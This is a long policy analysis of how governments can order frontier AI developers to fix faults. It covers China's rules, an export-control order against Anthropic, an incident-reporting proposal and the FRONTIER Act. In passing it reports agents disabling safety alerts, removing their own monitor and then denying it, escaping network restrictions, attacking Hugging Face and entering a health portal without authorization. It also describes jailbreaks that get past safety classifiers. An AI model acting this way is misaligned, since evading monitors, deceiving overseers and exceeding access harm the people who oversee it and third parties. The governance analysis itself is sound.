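Chinese regulators routinely order companies to "rectify" a fault by a deadline, and the country's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply this method to AI developers. If regulators find a violation and no other law sets a penalty, they can warn the developer, criticize it publicly and order a correction. If the developer refuses, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. Developers who discover illegal content in their model's output must also stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report it to the authorities.

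China's power is broad and quick to use, but it mostly concerns the content that models produce for the public. The 2023 rules exempt developers who have not offered a service to the public in mainland China, so a model's escape from a test network might fall outside them, as it might fall outside the EU's rules. Regulators could still use China's cybersecurity and data laws.

Rectification can be severe, as it was for DiDi, a ride-hailing company. In July 2021 the internet regulator had DiDi's app removed from app stores and told the company to correct its handling of personal data. A year later it fined DiDi about 8 billion yuan, and new users could not register until January 2023. As in the Texas A&M case, officials decided when the company had done enough. An American company would have had a far better chance of persuading a court to intervene.

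### Stretching older American statutes

Congress has passed no law specifically letting a federal agency correct a frontier developer's procedures, so an agency that wanted to do so soon would have to rely on an older statute. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) looked for statutes that could support federal tracking and licensing of frontier AI. It deliberately included far-fetched candidates and still concluded that existing law could not support a complete system.

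A corrective order is a narrower aim than licensing, but most of the statutes on their list fit it no better:

- **The Defense Production Act**, a Korean War law on industry and national defence, lets the president demand information. The Biden administration used it in 2024 to make developers report their safety tests. The president could use it to find out how an agent escaped, but information demands do not reach the repair. Congress last renewed the Act in 2019 for six years, so any use now also depends on later extensions.
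- **The Communications Act** lets the president close or seize certain electronic equipment in a national emergency. This might cover a data centre, but it is a power to halt.
- **Emergency economic powers and export controls** govern dealings with foreigners. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, but they are poorly suited to a fault in a developer's internal testing.
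- **Conditions on federal contracts** can specify exact procedures, as NIH grants do for laboratories. They bind only developers that want the government's business.

Critics of the Biden administration's reporting rule said the Defense Production Act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this was a weak argument against a demand for information. It would be a much stronger argument against an order to redesign a test network, because such an order has little to do with producing anything for national defence.

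*Loper Bright*, which left judges to decide what statutes mean, makes it riskier for agencies to stretch statutes this way. But the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for example by letting it regulate as "appropriate". The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC such discretion over its orders, so the NRC can still defend a broad choice of remedies. The Defense Production Act gives the president similar discretion, but only over what information to collect.

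The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices would probably survive a court challenge best, since courts have long accepted its use against poor data security. The agency could defend an order to close a connection after an escape that had exposed customers' records. It would have more trouble defending one after an escape that harmed nobody, even if engineers thought the next escape could be catastrophic, because it would have to prove that the developer's practice was already likely to cause consumers substantial injury.

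## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

The US government has once forced a frontier developer to withdraw its models over a security concern, using export law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The models returned on 1 July with a new safeguard that the order had not mentioned.

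### From a voluntary framework to a compulsory letter

Ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

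The executive order's section on testing ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize compulsory licensing of new models. Trump scrapped an earlier version of the order in May because he did not want to slow the race with China, and the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Straight Arrow News' *New executive order asks AI companies to share models with Trump admin*.

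Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. They share the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

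Researchers at Amazon then found a way around one of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention a refusal. It says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

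The letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 on a Friday evening. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

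Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Gizmodo reported that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern, and the company had to work out from its conversations with officials that the safeguard was the problem.

### What Anthropic changed

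The company's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list, and Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the repair. Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards.

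Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed vaguer commitments by Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on "protocols" for present and future models, and report malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The specific terms are secret, as Spencer Fane's lawyers point out, so it is unclear whether the government demanded the new classifier or Anthropic offered it.

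It is also unclear how much danger the repair removed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If so, Commerce shut down a product whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Commerce did not publish a technical assessment with its order, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence.

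### The order under the seven questions

| Question | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| What triggered it? | A report of a way around a safeguard, with no known harm |
| What did the agency have to find? | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Whom did it bind? | Anthropic alone |
| How exact was the change? | Exact about who must lose access, silent about any repair |
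| How fast did it take effect? | Within about 90 minutes |
| How could the operator challenge it? | Only by negotiating or suing, and it had to obey meanwhile |
| How did it end? | When Commerce withdrew it, with the right to impose it again |

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

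This letter went much further. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. Lutnick also cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

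Using a model remotely may not count as an export. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the department's position as a considerable stretch.

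Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis more plausible. The export regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. But that argument is much stronger for blocking dangerous answers than for stopping a Canadian from asking Fable about a contract.

Courts have less room to review an export-control order than one from the NRC or TSA. The export statute, as published on GovInfo, exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Commerce therefore did not need good cause to skip public comment, and a company cannot use the Act to challenge an order as arbitrary. It can still argue that the department exceeded its authority under the export statute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada,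 sued on 23 June, making that argument. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, far sooner than courts usually decide such cases.

The order also bypassed a check within the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, told Congress in July that "is informed" letters do not need their approval (S&P Global, 2026).

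### Why export law is a poor tool for corrections

Export law controls who may receive something, which has little to do with how a developer tests or protects a model. As written, the June order left Fable available to every American, including criminals who knew the technique. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments also lost Mythos, which many of them were using to find weaknesses in critical systems.

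The mismatch would be worse in the hypothetical escape from a test network. Commerce could forbid foreigners to use the agent, but American staff could keep testing it with the faulty connection open. A ban that covered the developer's foreign employees might remove the engineers who knew how to close it. Rozenshtein raises this danger about the June order.

Officials could offer to lift the ban once the developer had closed the connection, but the statute would not require them to put the terms of that bargain in writing. The CDC eventually gave Texas A&M a written list of what to fix, but Anthropic's customers never saw an equivalent document.

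The order led Anthropic to get a new classifier working in under three weeks, whereas TSA took a year to replace its unworkable pipeline directive. But an agency with the power to order corrections could have given Anthropic a deadline to block the technique and left the models running, if it judged the risk low enough. The law Commerce used did not give it that option.

### Requests, an unpublished framework and an accord

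The government has also influenced a model release without a second order of this kind. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI started with about 20 partners and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

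OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objected to making such a process the long-term default, because that would keep the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. Nobody had issued an order, so OpenAI and its customers had nothing to challenge.

The threat behind such requests became explicit in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they ignored the executive order's voluntary route. The NRC's letters after Three Mile Island carried a similar threat, but Congress had clearly given the NRC the power to enforce them, and plant owners had its demands in writing.

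Developers' rights and duties under the voluntary framework are harder to establish. Officials had until about 1 August to design it, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that the administration had still not released it. This left unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to the document, and a new developer could hardly prepare for a test without knowing its scope.

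The administration took a softer approach in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work and fix faults, an outside auditor, and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

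On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials who coordinate AI policy and must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and enforce it, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

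CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the SI Force met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process to prevent models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee is to aim to meet by then to review compliance.

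These promises address the hypothetical escape far more directly than the export order could. An auditor might well notice that nobody had checked the outgoing connection. But the auditor is due to start a month before the minimum standards are due, and the announced terms include no penalty for a company that rejects the auditor's advice. The FTC also relies on outside assessors, but it can sue a company that breaks the order requiring them.

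### Speed against scrutiny

Informal dealing has advantages in a field that changes this fast. Anthropic noted after the June episode that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a safeguard weakness, so a detailed rule written that month might have been wrong. Officials and engineers who talk every day can test a repair and adjust it if it blocks too many harmless requests. They can also discuss a weakness without revealing it to attackers, and a developer may be franker when its admissions will not appear in a public order.

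But nobody outside the talks can check whether the government asked for the right thing or whether the company did it. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying of Anthropic in September, "They've done what we asked", but customers and rival developers could not tell exactly what he had asked. Many observers suspected that the order was partly a punishment, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. A published finding might have addressed that suspicion. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

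Secrecy also limits what the rest of the industry can learn. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the weakness was as serious as Sacks maintained, other developers needed to know what to look for and what fix would satisfy officials. Anthropic maintained that it was minor, in which case the government had little reason to take two models away from everyone.

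The government can act quickly without this much secrecy. The NRC put its agreements with reactor owners into orders within 50 days of Three Mile Island, and in its 2002 security order it kept only the measures secret. On 30 June, Commerce could likewise have published Anthropic's commitments and the conditions for reimposing the controls, while withholding the details of the technique.

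## A 2025 proposal to give an agency this power over AI

In March 2025, fifteen months before the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, Ortega proposed a power designed for AI. The proposal, written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, would let a government agency investigate incidents involving frontier models and make all relevant developers change their procedures. It covers only threats to national security, such as large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and help with biological weapons.

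### What counts as an incident

Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", which is a type of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A narrower supporting claim might be that the model cannot help people without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

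Ortega defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". Suppose a developer claims that its model could not coach an attacker in intercepting communications at an electricity substation, then finds an attacker using the model that way. The developer would have to report this even if the attack never happens.

Ortega prefers this test to one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" death or other grave harms. A developer's staff may not know what is plausible. For example, if they learn that somebody plans to use their model to overload a water treatment plant's computers, they may have no water expert on call to assess the danger. A national security case requires the developer to think through much of this in advance.

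The definition also covers near misses, which many official definitions leave out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that there is no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses.

What developers must report depends heavily on how they word their claims. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a day to get past a model's safeguards, and 100 succeed. A developer that claimed to stop every attempt has 100 incidents to report. One that claimed to stop 99% has none, because it predicted this result. The definition therefore gives developers a reason to state their failure rate honestly, but also a reason to exaggerate it.

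Ortega does not say how strong the evidence against a claim must be. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the paper, describes an incident as something that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim. That sounds like a stricter standard, since a safety case can still hold when one of its claims is in doubt.

### What the agency could do

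The developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident and describe the events, their effects and its own response. Ortega accepts that a developer may not understand an incident by then, but the agency may need to act quickly. For example, if an attack brought down the electricity grid, the agency would coordinate grid companies and other parts of government to restore it.

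After the immediate danger had passed, the agency could use its "intelligence-gathering authority" to demand documents and access to the model for a root cause analysis. Its "security-strengthening authority" would then let it require developers to make the changes it recommended.

Ortega illustrates the regime with a hypothetical spear-phishing attack, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people:

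1. **Before release**, the developer's national security case admits that the model could help with a cyberattack, but claims that its safeguards are robust.
2. **The developer discovers** that somebody has used the model to prepare a spear-phishing attack on employees of the electricity grid. This weakens the claim about safeguards, so it is an incident.
3. **Six hours later**, the developer calls the agency's emergency line. It describes the attack, passes on what it knows about the attacker and explains that it has blocked the attacker's connections. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not begun and alerts law enforcement.
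4. **Twenty days after the report**, the agency begins its root cause analysis. It obtains the attacker's complete exchanges with the model and finds a new jailbreak, an input that gets past safeguards. The jailbreak had fooled Llama Guard, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. By varying the input repeatedly, investigators learn which parts of it mattered.
5. **The agency issues two orders.** The developer must add spear phishing to its national security case, as must any other developer that has not tested for it. The agency also creates a set of inputs that would have fooled Llama Guard, and developers must test new models against them before release.

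The first order changes a document, and the second changes how developers test their models. But Ortega sets no pass mark for the new tests, so a developer could apparently run them, get a poor result and still release the model. Other developers may also use different screening models, which some of the inputs would not have fooled.

It is unclear from the scenario who fixes the original jailbreak, or when. The developer has blocked one attacker, but anyone else who knows the technique could still use it when the investigation begins on day 20. In June 2026, Anthropic built and released a new classifier in about 20 days. Apollo Research's summary includes a more direct order for developers to amend the classifiers that detect jailbreaks.

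Both orders also bind developers that have had no incident, so American courts would probably treat them as rules, as the D.C. Circuit did with TSA's airport amendment.

### The argument from other industries

Ortega's argument for the regime is roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens could each kill thousands of people within months in the worst case, and AI may soon be able to as well.
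2. Government agencies in those industries can investigate incidents and make operators change their procedures.
3. An agency should therefore have similar powers over AI.

The evidence for the first premise includes a 1975 NRC report's estimate that the worst nuclear accident would kill 3,000 people soon after the event, and a separate estimate that an escaped pathogen could kill tens of millions. Ortega is also fairly cautious in the conclusion, calling the existing regimes "promising templates".

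Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because the scale of a possible disaster affects how much a remedy would be worth, not whether it would work. A corrective order works when officials can find the fault, identify a suitable repair and check that the operator has made it. Such an order does not require the possibility of thousands of deaths either, since TSA obtained detailed changes from pipeline companies after an attack that killed nobody.

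A stronger argument would compare the industries on the features that make corrective orders useful. Frontier AI shares some of these features. It has few developers, they know much more about their systems than the government does, and a weakness in one company's safeguards may exist in another's. But Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) point out in *When code isn't law* that nobody can directly analyse or audit a deep-learning system against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training. They still think the expert agencies that regulate aviation and nuclear power are worth adapting for AI.

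Comparisons can also help when the industries differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works, including Ortega's, and found that nuclear history often serves as a warning about what will not work for AI. TSA's unworkable password order for pipelines is a similar warning for people designing AI rules.

The second premise is true, but Ortega supports it with weak examples:

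| Ortega's example | What the agency did or may do |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | The NRC began a research programme, then issued a general fire rule in 1980 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The NRC placed inspectors at plants and began calculating the probability of accidents |
| Select agent laboratories | Inspectors may enter without warning and examine records |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | The FAA issued rules requiring reinforced cockpit doors |
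| Crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 | An FAA rule of 2013 raised co-pilots' minimum flying time from 190 to 1,500 hours |

None of these examples is an order to a named operator to correct a fault, and the resident inspector programme predates Three Mile Island. General rules of this kind can take years, which would be a poor fit for AI. Ortega could have cited the NRC's orders to plant owners or the FAA's airworthiness directives, which are much closer to the proposed power.

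### Finding the cause in a trained model

The agency's orders would depend on its root cause analysis, and the cause of a model's behaviour can be hard to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

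A more serious case came in October 2026. An OpenAI agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, and that the company said it had no "satisfying explanation".

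Outside investigators would have even more trouble. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that what they can establish depends on their access, and that methods for large models are often approximate. Different causes can also look alike. An agent may misbehave because of its training or because somebody planted false information in its memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a developer that confuses the two may retrain the model when it should have isolated the memory. If the agency made that mistake, it could impose the wrong repair on every developer.

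Ortega acknowledges that current tools cannot reliably explain why a model produced a given output. The agency would examine the model's inner workings mainly to speed up tests of its inputs and outputs. Such tests are enough in the spear-phishing scenario, because investigators can try variations on a jailbreak until they see what makes it work. They might not have explained why the agents disabled their monitors.

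Officials can often order a useful change without understanding the model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service through a gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI found the gap and added two independent blocks, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Its monitoring had detected the escape within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. An agency could order a developer to stop such runs faster without knowing why the agent had looked for a way out.

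### Safety cases that claim too little

Ortega admits that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each national security case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If somebody then used the model to create and spread malware, this would weaken that claim even if the case never mentioned malware.

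This would make it harder to avoid reporting by leaving a threat out. But staff on call would have to decide whether a risk was "unacceptable", which is hardly clearer than asking whether harm is "plausible". Developers could exploit the vagueness. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how car makers exploited unclear federal requirements by denying that defects existed or affected safety, though one company later recalled vehicles for the same defects.

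Prior review would also give the agency a stake in its own investigations, because if it had accepted a claim that later proved false, it would be investigating its own mistake as well as the developer's. Ortega gives both jobs to one agency, whereas the United States divides them in aviation between the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board.

### Events since March 2025 and gaps in the proposal

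Ortega wrote that publicly available AI systems appeared to pose little danger as of March 2025. OpenAI had recently raised its risk ratings of its own models from "low" to "medium". By August 2026 its models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Ortega also treated loss of control as the more speculative threat. That view is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

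That attack supports Ortega's warning about harm, but it would have fallen outside the proposed regime, which covers only models already released to the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings that its models were breaking out of test environments, including an alert on 27 June. An agency that received reports of those near misses might have ordered better isolation before the attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too, and it now looks necessary to extend the regime in this way.

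After the attack, OpenAI drew up its own plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, would publish independent findings. Under a version of Ortega's regime that covered internal use, the agency could investigate without the developer's consent and require more than the developer had offered.

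The 24-hour deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not limit how long discovery takes. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian health-service portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reported. A 24-hour rule would have shortened only the 30 days between discovery and notification. Ortega does not specify how hard developers must look for incidents. Automated monitoring may not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.

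Ortega also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though the company hosting such a model might have to report incidents. Corrections would be harder because a developer could add a safeguard to its next version but not to copies people already had.

The proposal has no criteria for when the agency should investigate or order a change. Ortega says changes should be proportionate to the threat but does not say who would judge whether they are. The proposal also has no appeal procedure, so Congress would have to decide whether a developer must obey an order while challenging it.

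### Designs that separate reporting from enforcement

Most other academic proposals focus on collecting reports and learning from them. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People report mistakes more freely when they do not expect punishment, but holding a company responsible requires naming it and acting on the report.

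Aviation deals with this partly by sending voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975.

A similar scheme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none.

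Other researchers would separate investigation from enforcement. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to improve EU incident reporting by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators, as in aviation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests a safety board to analyse the root causes of significant AI incidents.

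Ortega's agency would receive the reports, investigate them and order the changes. This would be quick, and the officials who saw the evidence would also choose the changes. But because any report could lead to an order, developers would have a reason to interpret their duty to report narrowly. Congress could require reports only for the most serious events and let employees report near misses confidentially to a separate body. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody.

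## The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give federal officials power over frontier developers, but none is law. The main bills would all let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ over whether officials could also make a developer repair the fault that caused an accident. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these bills, because two of them appeared two days after OpenAI took responsibility for it.

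### The Hugging Face attack

According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the agents that escaped from OpenAI's hacking test and broke into Hugging Face used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI came forward on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

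Switching safeguards off can be reasonable in such a test, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But then only the isolation of the test machines protects everyone else. An official might sensibly have told OpenAI to close every route from those machines to the internet, check before each run that the routes were closed, and have someone ready to stop a run as soon as an alarm sounded.

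OpenAI had missed warnings of earlier escapes, so an order in June might have prevented the attack. To be useful in a case like this, a power must cover unreleased models, and officials must be able to use it before the harm is catastrophic.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, so the power would cover unreleased prototypes. The bill includes no delay between its enactment and the start of this power.

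The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

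If the full finding is not ready, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If Commerce had served such an order on OpenAI on 22 July, the timetable would have been:

1. **1 August:** OpenAI's last day to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, much as the NRC's staff must when a plant owner challenges an order's immediate effect.
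2. **31 August:** the last day for the Secretary to decide, if OpenAI had waited until 1 August to apply.
3. **5 September:** the provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order and a written finding.
4. **4 December:** a final order issued on 5 September lapses after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

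OpenAI could have asked a court to suspend the provisional order only by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. It could have challenged the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but would have had to obey it unless the court ruled otherwise. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Forty-five days is a long time to go without court review, but the bill contains more checks than export law did in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days, and publish final orders, with redactions. Commerce also couldn't keep issuing provisional orders based on the same facts.

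### How a halt order could require a repair

Section 8 authorizes only suspensions and restrictions, but the Secretary could define a restriction by the presence or absence of "specified safeguards or security measures". After the July attack, for example, an order might have barred OpenAI from testing agents' hacking abilities on any machine that could reach the internet. OpenAI could have resumed testing once it had isolated the machines from the internet.

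Every order must also state the criteria for lifting it. If some corrective action would remove the imminent danger, the order must describe that action. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift the order, and must lift it once the developer meets the criteria. A developer would be in a much better position than Texas A&M, which waited two months for a full list of what to fix and then had no date for a decision.

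This comes close to a corrective order, but a developer could comply by not running the tests. The Secretary would also struggle to make a change in procedure last. Once OpenAI had closed the connection, it could argue that the imminent danger was over and the order had to end. If the order ended, OpenAI could stop checking the network before each run. Commerce might reply that the danger would return without the order, but it would have to make a new finding of this every 90 days.

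The high threshold is a bigger problem. Public accounts of the July attack describe intrusions into computers, not dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Commerce could argue that hundreds of agents loose on the internet might easily have disrupted a hospital or a power company. But the run was over when OpenAI came forward, so officials would have had to show that OpenAI was about to repeat the test with the same weakness. Their case would have been even weaker in June, when they could have cited only a few near misses.

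Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should prevent some improvised orders like the one against Anthropic in June. However, Commerce's stated reason for that order was use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could give the same reason to avoid section 8.

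### Framework rules and private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act has milder measures that fit the July attack better. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, even if nobody was hurt. California's law covers losses of control only if they kill or injure someone.

The under secretary would also write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, after public comment, and review them every year. A rule could require all large developers to isolate machines used for hacking tests. But writing the rule would take months unless officials could show good cause for skipping public comment.

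The bill's drafting may also leave a gap, which Congress could fix with one sentence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" these minimum requirements. But the section of the bill that requires developers to write a framework does not mention the minimum requirements, and its penalties of up to $1 million a day apply only to violations of that section. A developer could argue that it need only follow the framework it wrote, even if that framework falls short of the federal minimum.

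The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government, to assess their safety measures at least every six months. After an incident, the under secretary could demand an extra assessment. The verifier would recommend corrective actions, and for a regular assessment the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond. The verifier would then give its opinion on whether the planned response was enough, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the under secretary.

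Suppose a verifier had told OpenAI to put two independent blocks between its test machines and the internet, and OpenAI had agreed to only one. The bill would penalize OpenAI for failing to reply, but not for rejecting the advice. The under secretary would know about the disagreement but could do little to settle it, because the Secretary can issue orders only when a catastrophe is imminent. Many serious faults would warrant a recommendation but not meet the standard for an emergency order.

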